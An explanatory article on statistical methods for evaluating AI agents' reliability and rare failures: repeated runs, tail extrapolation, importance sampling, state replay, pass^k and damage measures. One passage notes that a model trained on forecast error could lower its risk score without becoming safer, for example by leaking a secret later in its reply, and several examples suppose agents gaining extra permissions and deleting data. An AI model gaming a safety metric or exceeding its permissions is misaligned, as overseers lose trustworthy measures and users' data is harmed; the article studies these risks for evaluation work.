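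Real results are often close to the first case. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software problems. It succeeded every time on 77 problems and never on 28. Judging by the published counts, two runs of the same problem had the same result roughly 90% of the time, compared with the 56% expected if all runs were independent. The 1,200 runs therefore estimated the average success rate less precisely than 200 runs, each on a different problem, would have.

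Repeated runs are still the right test for a company that performs the same migration every night.

### Extrapolating from the largest values

Counting failures leaves out near misses. If an evaluator can measure something continuous, such as how long each step takes, they can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate from the largest values in a sample how likely even larger ones are.

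One approach is to divide the data into equal blocks and keep only the largest value, or block maximum, from each. An agent's run is a natural block, with its slowest step as the maximum. If the maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable distribution as the blocks grow, that distribution must have the form

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − m)/s)^(−1/ξ)),

where m sets the location, s the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the shape. This is the generalised extreme value distribution. Keeping one value per block is wasteful, because a run with three very slow steps contributes only the slowest.

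The other approach keeps every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amounts by which these values exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s generally differs here, but ξ is the same. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and its mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. The earlier example of retries, in which one step in k + 1 needs more than k attempts, has ξ = 1. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/s), and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. A lognormal tail has ξ = 0 in the limit, but it can look like a power law at the thresholds that real samples allow.

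Suppose a company times 1,000 steps, and 40 take more than ten minutes. Of those 40, half exceed the ten-minute threshold by more than ten minutes, and a quarter by more than 25 minutes. According to the formula, the median excess is s(2^ξ − 1)/ξ and the 0.75 quantile is s(4^ξ − 1)/ξ. Their ratio is 2^ξ + 1, because 4^ξ − 1 = (2^ξ − 1)(2^ξ + 1). Here the ratio is 2.5, so 2^ξ = 1.5 and ξ is about 0.58. Setting the median excess to ten minutes then gives s of about 11.7 minutes.

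The chance that a step takes more than 10 + y minutes is therefore 0.04 × (1 + y/20)^(−1.71). One step in 10,000 takes more than 11 hours. About 0.5% of steps take more than an hour, so if step times are independent, 38% of 100-step runs include at least one step that long.

The estimate for one step in 10,000 is very sensitive to the data:

| 0.75 quantile of the excess | Estimated ξ | Time exceeded by one step in 10,000 |
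|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0 | 1.6 hours |
| 25 minutes | 0.58 | 11 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 67 hours |

With only 40 long steps, the 0.75 quantile has a standard error of about seven minutes, so chance alone could produce any of these rows. Maximum likelihood would be somewhat more precise because it uses all 40 values, but any method would have to extrapolate from 1,000 steps to a one-in-10,000 event.

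### From evaluation to deployment

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close an agent came to failing, so extreme value theory needs a measure that does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability that a query produces a given bad response. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one in a million chance of complying. These probabilities vary enormously across queries, and the few largest account for much of the risk.

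The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million probability of producing a bad response, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand probability. This tenfold increase in rarity halves −ln p, where p is the minimum probability, so p rises to its square root. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 3%, and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least 18%. Testers could therefore see signs of a serious problem from a thousand queries, even if the model gave no bad response to any of them.

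Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a lognormal fitted to all the scores. Since 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been far off. The lognormal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

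The straight line's advantage over the lognormal was greater for predicting what share of queries would exceed a given probability. The straight line was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the lognormal by a factor of at least 2,000. The lognormal describes typical queries well enough, but small errors in its tail cause huge errors in the estimated frequency of rare queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. A smaller test that sampled whole responses also gave accurate forecasts. All the tests used single responses or multiple-choice answers. To apply the method to an agent, an evaluator would need each task's failure probability, which could take thousands of runs per task to estimate.

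*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the method on eleven language models, using real user prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the method underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word. The forecast is too low when the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, or when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of input. For instance, if 0.32% of prompts are of a dangerous kind, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. No formula can extrapolate from ordinary prompts to dangerous ones that behave differently.

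Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting formula. They repeatedly split a set of training tasks into a small evaluation and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment's results from the evaluation. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank about eightfold. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

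Another test used an agent that makes a series of moves through a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent simply to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, which brought its reduction to a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the other training.

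A model trained this way could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. By the 3/n rule, this still allows a leak rate of up to 0.04%, or more if the replies weren't independent.

### Making rare failures common

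Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count, then corrects for the increase. The evaluator alters the model so that it fails more often. Each failure is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose a failure has a one in 10,000 chance under the original model and a one in ten chance under the altered model. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original model would probably contain no failures.

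Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to a model's internal activations. They also use the results to forecast risk on new queries. They measure the probability of any answer that an AI judge considers harmful, whereas Jones and colleagues' main tests used a single harmful sentence. Rewording a query without changing its meaning could raise that probability from about one in a million to 19%, so an estimate for one wording may be of little use for another.

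*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. An evaluator can also train for a necessary part of the failure instead of the whole failure. For example, to study an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, an evaluator could train it to issue delete commands more often, then count only the runs in which it deleted important data. Yang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it on an agent.

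Reichherzer and colleagues start with two versions of a model, before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, then continue past the earlier version until failures become common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how fast its logarithm is changing, then extend the logarithm in a straight line back to the original models to estimate their failure rates.

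| Method | What it was tested on | Reported saving | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Single replies, with failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Close to direct counts for most queries |
| Yang and colleagues | Texts of up to 50 tokens, with events as rare as 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, on average over the rarest events |
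| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short pieces of code, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled outputs instead of up to hundreds of thousands | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

None of these three methods has been tested on a language model that uses tools over many steps. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid agent takes many steps, but it is a small navigation program.

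The savings also depend on how rare the failure is. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, Yang and colleagues' method needed 12 times fewer samples than direct counting but, including training, used about 60 times more computing. All three methods require access to a model's weights or its full word probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

Importance sampling can also miss some kinds of failure. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database in one run in 10,000, half the time because it confuses two names and half the time because it misreads a setting. The altered agent confuses the names in 10% of runs but misreads the setting in only one run in 100,000. A thousand runs will probably contain only the first kind of failure, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. If the second kind appears once, it has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to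 about 50 times the true rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw errors like these on their more complex programming tasks. Where the altered model rarely produced the original model's failures, reweighting gave estimates from about 75 times too low to 11 times too high. Their straight-line method was usually closer, although one of its estimates was eight times too low and another five times too high. An evaluator can identify the missing failures only by doing the large direct count that reweighting is meant to avoid.

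Long runs make the weights less reliable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the logarithms of the step weights are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, a weighted sample of runs is as precise as an unweighted sample 37% as large. After 1,000 steps, it is only as precise as an unweighted sample 1/22,000 as large, because a few runs carry almost all the weight. This may be the main obstacle to using these methods on long agentic tasks.

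An alternative is to build up rare outputs gradually. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrite the end of a text and tend to keep versions that are closer to the rare behaviour. They used this method to study unusually hard-to-read children's stories from a very small model. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none of those with a probability below about one in 100,000.

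### Testing the shape of a tail

An evaluator who extrapolates also has to decide what kind of tail the data have. The usual candidates are a lognormal, a power law (with density proportional to x^(−α)), and a truncated power law (with density proportional to x^(−α)e^(−λx)), which looks like a power law until x is large enough for the exponential factor to dominate.

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but a nearly straight line is weak evidence for one because a lognormal can look almost the same. The slope of a lognormal density on these axes is −1 − ln(x/median)/σ². For the cost of coding sessions, with σ = 2.35, the slope changes by only about 0.4 over a tenfold range, which is hard to detect in a few hundred noisy values.

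A better procedure starts by finding where the tail begins. For each possible cutoff, the evaluator fits a power law to the values above it by maximum likelihood, then keeps the cutoff that gives the smallest maximum gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. To check the fit, the evaluator generates many artificial samples from the fitted distribution and repeats the fitting procedure on each. If fewer than 10% of them fit as badly as the real data, the power law describes the data poorly. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the candidate distributions on the same tail. Vuong's version of the test treats the comparison as undecided when the total difference in log-likelihood is small relative to its standard error.

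Song and Cai (2027) used this kind of procedure in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* to study how often agents revisit states stored in their memory. They analysed only tails with at least 100 values. Agents that moved at random mostly produced patterns consistent with a lognormal distribution, while agents guided by a language model gave the clearest matches to a truncated power law. Song and Cai rightly claim only that the data are compatible with these distributions, since a small sample can be compatible with several.

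In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) applied similar tests to 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. For example, they measured how many further subtasks followed when an agent delegated one. A truncated power law with α between 2 and 3 fitted significantly better than a lognormal or a plain power law. The plain power law is a truncated one with λ = 0, so the truncated version always fits at least as well, and a fair test has to allow for that. Interactions in the same run also influence one another, so they contain less information than the same number of independent values.

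Neither study measures how difficult an agent's steps are. A memory that an agent consults often may be easy to use, and a long chain of delegation may succeed at every step. The studies are useful here only as examples of the procedure.

A truncated power law isn't strictly heavy-tailed, because its tail eventually falls exponentially. The truncation may come from a limit on run length, so an evaluator should repeat the test with a higher limit and see whether the truncation point moves.

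### Re-running steps from saved states

Pushkin and Abbé could test single moves easily because a puzzle position is the whole state. For other tasks, an evaluator has to save the state before each step and re-run the agent from there many times to estimate that step's success rate.

For the 100-step migration, testing every step 100 times would take 10,000 actions, the same as 100 complete runs. A first round of ten tests per step would find the hard steps with fewer actions. A step with a 50% success rate has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, while a step with a 99.9% success rate has a 1% chance of failing any. The evaluator could then test the two or three suspicious steps another 100 times each to estimate their success rates with a standard error of about five percentage points. This procedure would take about 1,300 actions and find steps that often fail, but it would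 not find a step that deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 attempts.

Shen and colleagues came closest to this with real software problems. They rebuilt the intermediate states of 47 failed runs, restarted the agent from those states, and ran it to the end. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per failed run. They started with eight continuations at regular intervals, added more where the chance of success seemed to fall sharply, and used 32 on each side of the largest drop.

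They measured the chance of completing the task from each state, not the success rate of each step. If V is the chance of completing the task and p is the step's success rate, then

V before the step = p × (V after a correct step) + (1 − p) × (V after a wrong step).

If a wrong step always makes the run fail, the last term is zero and p equals V before the step divided by V after a correct step. Estimating this ratio requires runs continued from the state after a correct step, but the next state recorded in a failed run may follow a wrong step.

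The largest drops in a failed run's chance of success can therefore happen at the easiest steps, so a large drop is not evidence of a hard step. Suppose the migration has only two hard steps, and the agent succeeds at each half the time. Before the first, the chance of completing the task is about 25%, so a fatal mistake there lowers it by about 25 percentage points. After both, the chance is nearly 100%, so a rare fatal mistake on an easy step lowers it by almost 100 points.

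The sample also leaves out the tasks where very hard steps are most likely. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs only from the 21 problems that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts, which excluded the 28 it never solved. They could exactly reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried to replay, because the others printed values that changed each time. The runs they couldn't reproduce may differ in difficulty from those they could.

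Reading a run is a poor substitute for these experiments. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps. They measured no drop at 64 of them. Some real drops may have been missed, because with as few as 16 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 18 percentage points. Even so, only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop.

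### What a saved state leaves out

A saved state has to include everything that could affect the agent's next action. For a simulated customer-service agent, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the agent's memory and the databases behind its tools. The coding system *RippleCP* (2026) saves files and the conversation but not running programs, so a step that depends on a live server could be harder after a restart than in the original run. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running programs and browser memory, but it has to close network connections and can't guarantee that a restored run will continue the same way if it involves outside services.

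Replaying the earlier actions can replace saving the state, but only if the actions have the same effects each time. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses replay for two text-based games whose software can't save a position. On a real computer screen, a window may open later than before and the replay may drift from the original run, so *Lost in Recovery* (2026) allows up to three replay attempts.

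Saving full states need not slow an experiment much. In tests of *Planarian* (2026), a state-saving system, most of the time spent saving and copying full states overlapped with waiting for the language model. The continuations usually take the most resources, so experimenters may be tempted to run only a few. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, runs four continuations from each saved state at first, and borderline cases get 16. It uses a deliberately low estimate of the success rate so that a few lucky continuations don't make a state look safe. A low estimate is sensible for deciding whether a robot can recover, but using one to measure step difficulty would make steps look harder than they are.

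An evaluator should also save states from several runs and test each of them. If the agent reaches the merging step with cleanly formatted records in some runs and badly formatted ones in others, tests from one saved state cover only one of these situations.

Saved states could also reduce the number of actions needed to study rare catastrophic failures. In a copy of the company's systems, an evaluator could restart the agent just before it deletes the old database and let it take only that step. Thirty thousand tests would then take 30,000 actions, instead of the three million needed for complete 100-step runs. The evaluator could also use importance sampling on this one step, without multiplying weights over the whole run. The result would apply only to the saved states, so it would miss wrong deletions caused by an unusual mistake earlier in the migration.

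## What should evaluators report instead of an average?

Evaluators usually publish an agent's average success rate, and sometimes its typical cost. If they ran each task several times, they can also tell from the same records whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time, how much its most expensive runs cost, and how much damage it does.

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 tasks that would each take a person about two hours. The tasks form 20 families of five similar tasks, such as five database migrations. Each agent attempts every task ten times, and the company stops any run that reaches $50. Each agent succeeds in 80% of its 1,000 runs and has a median cost of $2 per run. The company also tests both agents on tasks of other lengths to estimate each agent's time horizon.

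| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks passed in all ten runs, in some, in none | 10, 90, 0 | 70, 20, 10 |
| pass^5 | 32% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 100% | 90% |
| Cost per run: median, 90th and 99th percentiles | $2, $3.80, $6.40 | $2, $13.70, over $50 |
| Mean cost per run | $2.27 | $5.36 |
| Runs stopped at the $50 limit | 0% | 1.6% |
| Damage per run: mean, 99th percentile | $124, $1,000 | $21, $1,000 |
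| Average damage in the worst 1% of runs | $10,500 | $1,000 |
| 95% interval for pass@1, resampling families | 78% to 82% | 65% to 93% |
| 50%, 80% and 95% horizons, log-logistic curve | 6.3 hours, 2 hours, 33 minutes | 14.5 hours, 2 hours, 13 minutes |
| The same horizons, Weibull curve | 6.3 hours, 2 hours, 27 minutes | 14.5 hours, 2 hours, 9 minutes |

### Success on each task

Agent A passed all ten runs on 10 tasks, nine runs on 27 tasks, eight on 31, seven on 20, six on 9 and five on 3. Agent B passed all ten runs on 70 tasks, five on 20 and none on 10. A bar chart of these counts is the most useful addition to an average success rate, because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

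The variance of the counts helps separate real differences between tasks from luck. If every task had the same 80% success rate, the number of successes in ten runs would have a variance of 10 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 1.6. Agent A's counts have a variance of 1.5, so chance alone could explain them. Agent B's have a variance of 11, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others.

An evaluator should inspect any task that an agent never passes, because the task itself may be broken. While building *τ-bench*, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. The benchmark also has 50 simulated airline tasks, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of them in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

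Two models can have the same best score but differ in reliability. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but Qwen's scores varied so much that its best was not typical. Three runs of one task are weak evidence about either model in general, but they show why a single run is a poor basis for choosing between them.

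### Success every time

The subset count for pass^k can be written as a formula. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. When c is smaller than k, the estimate is zero.

The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If the runs are independent, each group has probability p^k of containing only successes, where p is the task's success rate. The expected share is therefore p^k, so the estimate is unbiased. For a task that Agent A passed eight times out of ten, 56 of the 252 groups of five runs contain only successes, or 22%. Averaging over all 100 tasks gives the 32% in the table.

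Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs per task, and additional runs make the estimate much more precise. For 100 tasks like Agent A's, the standard error of pass^5 is 4.7 percentage points with five runs per task and 2.9 with ten.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is the chance that two more runs of a task succeed, given that one has. The corresponding ratio for five runs is 0.40 for Agent A and 0.88 for Agent B. The ratio leaves out tasks that an agent never passes, so an agent that always passes one task in a hundred and always fails the rest would have a ratio of 1. Evaluators should therefore publish the ratio only alongside pass@1.

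If an agent passes a task five times out of five, the estimated pass^5 for that task is 100%. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a mean success rate of 86% per attempt, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below 61%. *Don't Pass@𝑘* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) recommends Bayesian estimates with intervals because pass@k can produce unstable rankings when each model has only a few attempts.

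### Time and cost

The company needs the median, mean, and 90th and 99th percentiles of cost, along with the spending limit and the share of runs that reached it. It should report running time the same way. Agent B's 99th percentile cost is "over $50" because more than 1% of its runs hit the limit, and its mean of $5.36 applies only with that limit in place.

Estimating a high percentile takes many runs. A sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none above the true 99th percentile, in which case even its highest value is too low an estimate. An evaluator needs 299 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one above the 99th percentile, compared with 29 for the 90th. With 1,000 runs, about ten should lie above the 99th percentile, which is enough for a rough estimate.

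### Damage

Suppose the company grades the damage from every run in dollars. A minor case costs $50 of an employee's time, a moderate one costs $1,000 to repair, and a severe one, such as deleting data with no backup, costs $20,000. Agent A has 181 minor cases, 15 moderate and 5 severe. One of the severe cases happened in a run that completed its task, so grading only the failed runs would have missed it. Agent B has 188 minor cases, 12 moderate and none severe.

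Financial risk managers summarise such losses with two measures, which *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines. Value at risk is a quantile of the losses, and conditional value at risk is the average loss beyond that quantile. To calculate conditional value at risk for the worst 1% of 1,000 runs, the company averages the ten largest losses. Agent A's ten largest are five of $20,000 and five of $1,000, which average $10,500. Agent B's are all $1,000.

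The 99th percentile of damage is $1,000 for both agents. It shows where the worst 1% of runs begins but not how bad those runs are, so it can be the same whether they end in a $1,000 repair or the permanent loss of a database.

Conditional value at risk can be imprecise because the estimate depends on only a few runs. Five severe cases in 1,000 independent runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.16% to 1.2%. The average damage in Agent A's worst 1% of runs would be roughly $4,000 at the low rate and $20,000 at the high rate. If the two agents were equally likely to do severe damage, all five cases would still come from the same agent one time in sixteen. The company has some evidence that Agent B is safer, but not enough to rely on.

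Dollar amounts may also be little more than guesses when the damage is a privacy breach or a lost customer. Evaluators should therefore report the number of cases at each grade alongside the average, and describe every severe case.

### Intervals that respect task families

Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give both agents a 95% interval of 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. That is about right for Agent A, whose failures are spread evenly over the families. But suppose the ten tasks Agent B never passes make up two whole families, and the 20 it passes half the time make up four more. The interval would then be too narrow for Agent B, because the company has evidence from 20 kinds of task rather than 1,000 independent tests.

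To allow for this, the company can draw 20 families at random with replacement, keeping all the tasks and runs in each, and recalculate pass@1. Some families will appear more than once and others not at all. The company can repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which for Agent B runs from 65% to 93%. The same procedure gives intervals for pass^5, mean cost and the other measures, without any new runs.

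*APIFlow-Bench* resamples its simulated online services in this way. Treating runs as independent would have made its intervals roughly half as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error formula that serves the same purpose. For one reading test with several questions about each passage, the formula gave a standard error three times as large as the usual one.

The right interval also depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the company will only ever run these 100 tasks, the only uncertainty is how often each agent succeeds on each task. Agent B's interval is then 1.5 points either side of 80%, and Agent A's is 2.5 points either side. So Agent B is more predictable than Agent A on these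 tasks, but less predictable on new kinds of task.

When comparing two agents, the company should use the same randomly drawn families for both in each resample and recalculate the difference. As Miller explains, agents tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing two separate intervals. Resampling can't add kinds of tasks that the benchmark lacks, so even a carefully calculated interval may be too narrow for work unlike anything in the benchmark.

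### Time horizons

Both agents have an 80% horizon of two hours. Agent B's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so its 50% horizon is more than twice Agent A's, but its 95% horizon is less than half as long. A company that saw only the 50% horizons would probably choose Agent B for short, routine tasks, where Agent A fails less often.

Publishing the results of two curves shows how much a horizon estimate depends on the choice of formula rather than on the data. Here the horizons from the log-logistic and Weibull curves agree at 50% and 80% reliability but differ by a fifth to a third at 95%. If two curves fit equally well but give very different horizons at some level of reliability, the evaluator should report the range or leave that level out.

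Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix of such diagnostics in METR's November 2026 update.

### Which agent to choose

Agent A suits work that the company can check automatically and retry safely, such as fixing bugs in a copy of its software that has good tests. Agent A fixes nearly everything within five attempts. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones and the company stops at the first success, Agent A costs about $2.90 per task. Agent B costs about $8.50 per task, including five attempts at each task that it can't do, and still leaves a tenth of the tasks unsolved. Working in a copy also limits the harm from Agent A's rare severe mistakes.

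Agent B is the better choice for a job that runs unattended every night in a live system, if the job is one of the 70 it always passed. Agent A would fail about one night in five and do severe damage about once in 200 nights. But ten successes in ten runs are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Before relying on Agent B, the company should run the job at least 59 times on a copy of the system. If every run succeeds, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

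If the company attempts many varied tasks once each, both agents should complete about 80% of them. Agent A would cost less than half as much, so the choice depends on whether the company can prevent severe damage another way, such as with backups.

### When an average is the right figure

A company planning 10,000 runs should budget with the mean, because high and low costs largely cancel out over that many runs. Agent A will cost about $22,700 and Agent B about $53,600. If Agent B's true mean is $5.36 and the runs are independent, there is a 95% chance that its total will be within about $1,800 of the forecast. Percentiles of single runs add little to this decision, but the company should allow for error in the mean, which it estimated from only 1,000 runs.

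Similarly, pass@1 is the right measure for predicting how many of a large number of varied tasks an agent will complete. When attempts are harmless and use few resources, and a dependable check is available, pass@k is better, because pass^k would penalise an agent for failures that matter little.

Estimating an average also takes fewer runs than estimating a tail. An evaluator with 50 runs can usefully estimate the mean success rate, but the 99th percentile of those runs would be close to the largest value observed. With so few runs, it is more informative to leave that percentile out than to report it to two decimal places.

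### How many runs are enough?

The figures in the next table are rough guides, based on the assumption that runs of the same task are independent and that the tasks are varied.

| What to report | Data needed | With only 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | About 250 unrelated tasks for a margin of 5 points at 80% success | Keep, with its interval |
| Differences between tasks | Two runs per task to detect them, ten for a bar chart | Keep the agreement between two runs |
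| pass^k | At least k runs per task, preferably 2k | Report only pass^2 |
| Median, mean and 90th percentile of cost | About 100 runs | Keep |
| 99th percentile of cost | About 1,000 runs | Drop |
| Average damage in the worst 1% of runs | At least 1,000 runs | List every damaging run instead |
| Intervals that resample families | About 20 families, no extra runs | Keep |
| 50% and 80% horizons | Over 100 tasks of widely varying length | Drop unless the tasks already vary enough |

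With 200 runs, the company could attempt each of the 100 tasks twice. Both runs would have the same result on about 68% of tasks for Agent A and 89% for Agent B, with standard errors of five points or less. Two runs per task would therefore show the main difference between these agents, although they can't measure pass^5.

New tasks improve the precision of an average more than repeated runs do. In an example by Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question six times instead of once cuts the variance of the average by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. With a budget of 600 runs, running 600 different questions once each gives a variance less than 40% as large as running 100 questions six times each. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, so an evaluator who wants to measure it on a fixed budget has to accept a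 less precise average.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing agents on a fixed benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding agent configurations ten times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a real improvement of two points would typically take nine runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting one point would take 36. Scores still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which should remove deliberate randomness from its choice of words.

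An evaluator who can't afford to run the whole benchmark can run part of it. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used published results to find how many tasks are needed to tell which of two agents scored higher. A sample was large enough if it covered every group of tasks in proportion, reached the wrong conclusion at most 5% of the time in either direction, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, 25% in τ-bench, and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

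These fractions depend on how close the competing agents are, so they won't necessarily hold for new agents. Being able to leave a comparison undecided is more widely useful. Evaluators can report that they found no clear winner in a small evaluation, and the company can then spend more on the comparisons that matter to it.

### What evaluators publish now

*τ-bench* introduced pass^k in 2024 but kept average success as its main measure for comparing agents. Other benchmarks have since adopted pass^k. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations that use tools, reports it alongside pass@k. In APIFlow-Bench, pass^k separated models by 44 points, compared with 7 for pass@5.

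But Bjarnason and colleagues describe one run per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and say that few publications state how many runs they used. A single run can't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. In their tests, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

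Cost is one reason for the slow change. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks harder, reports pass^1 and some pass^3 results without error bars, and explains that more runs would have cost too much. But an evaluator can calculate an interval without more runs, by resampling tasks from the existing results. *evalci* (2026), a free library, calculates intervals and comparisons from a table of results for each question, and allows for repeated runs.

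Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to measure agent reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and artificial faults. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, how well agents predict their own failures, and safety. Over that period, the combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

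The τ-bench results are less certain than the GAIA results because they come from only 26 tasks. If an agent got the same result every time it tried a given task, a success rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of about ±15 percentage points.

Some of the measures are also easy to misread. Consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. Agent A would score 0.42 and Agent B 0.80, but an agent that failed every run would score a perfect 1. With only five runs, the measure is also biased upwards. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average. Consistency of cost depends on the standard deviation divided by the mean. In five runs that ratio can't exceed about 2.2, and once it reaches that limit, a longer tail can't lower the score any further.

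Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the combined score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the other 1%. But their separate safety score has a similar weakness. They multiply the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Their chart of violations at each level of severity avoids this problem, and conditional value at risk would too if the weights reflected the real difference in harm.

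Official guidance is less developed for agents than for language models in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, that covers both. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It asks for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and for reports to include the variance on each task, the worst outcomes and the distribution of failure severity.

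The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI bodies from ten governments, published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to the NIST draft and to Rabanser and colleagues for advice on agents.
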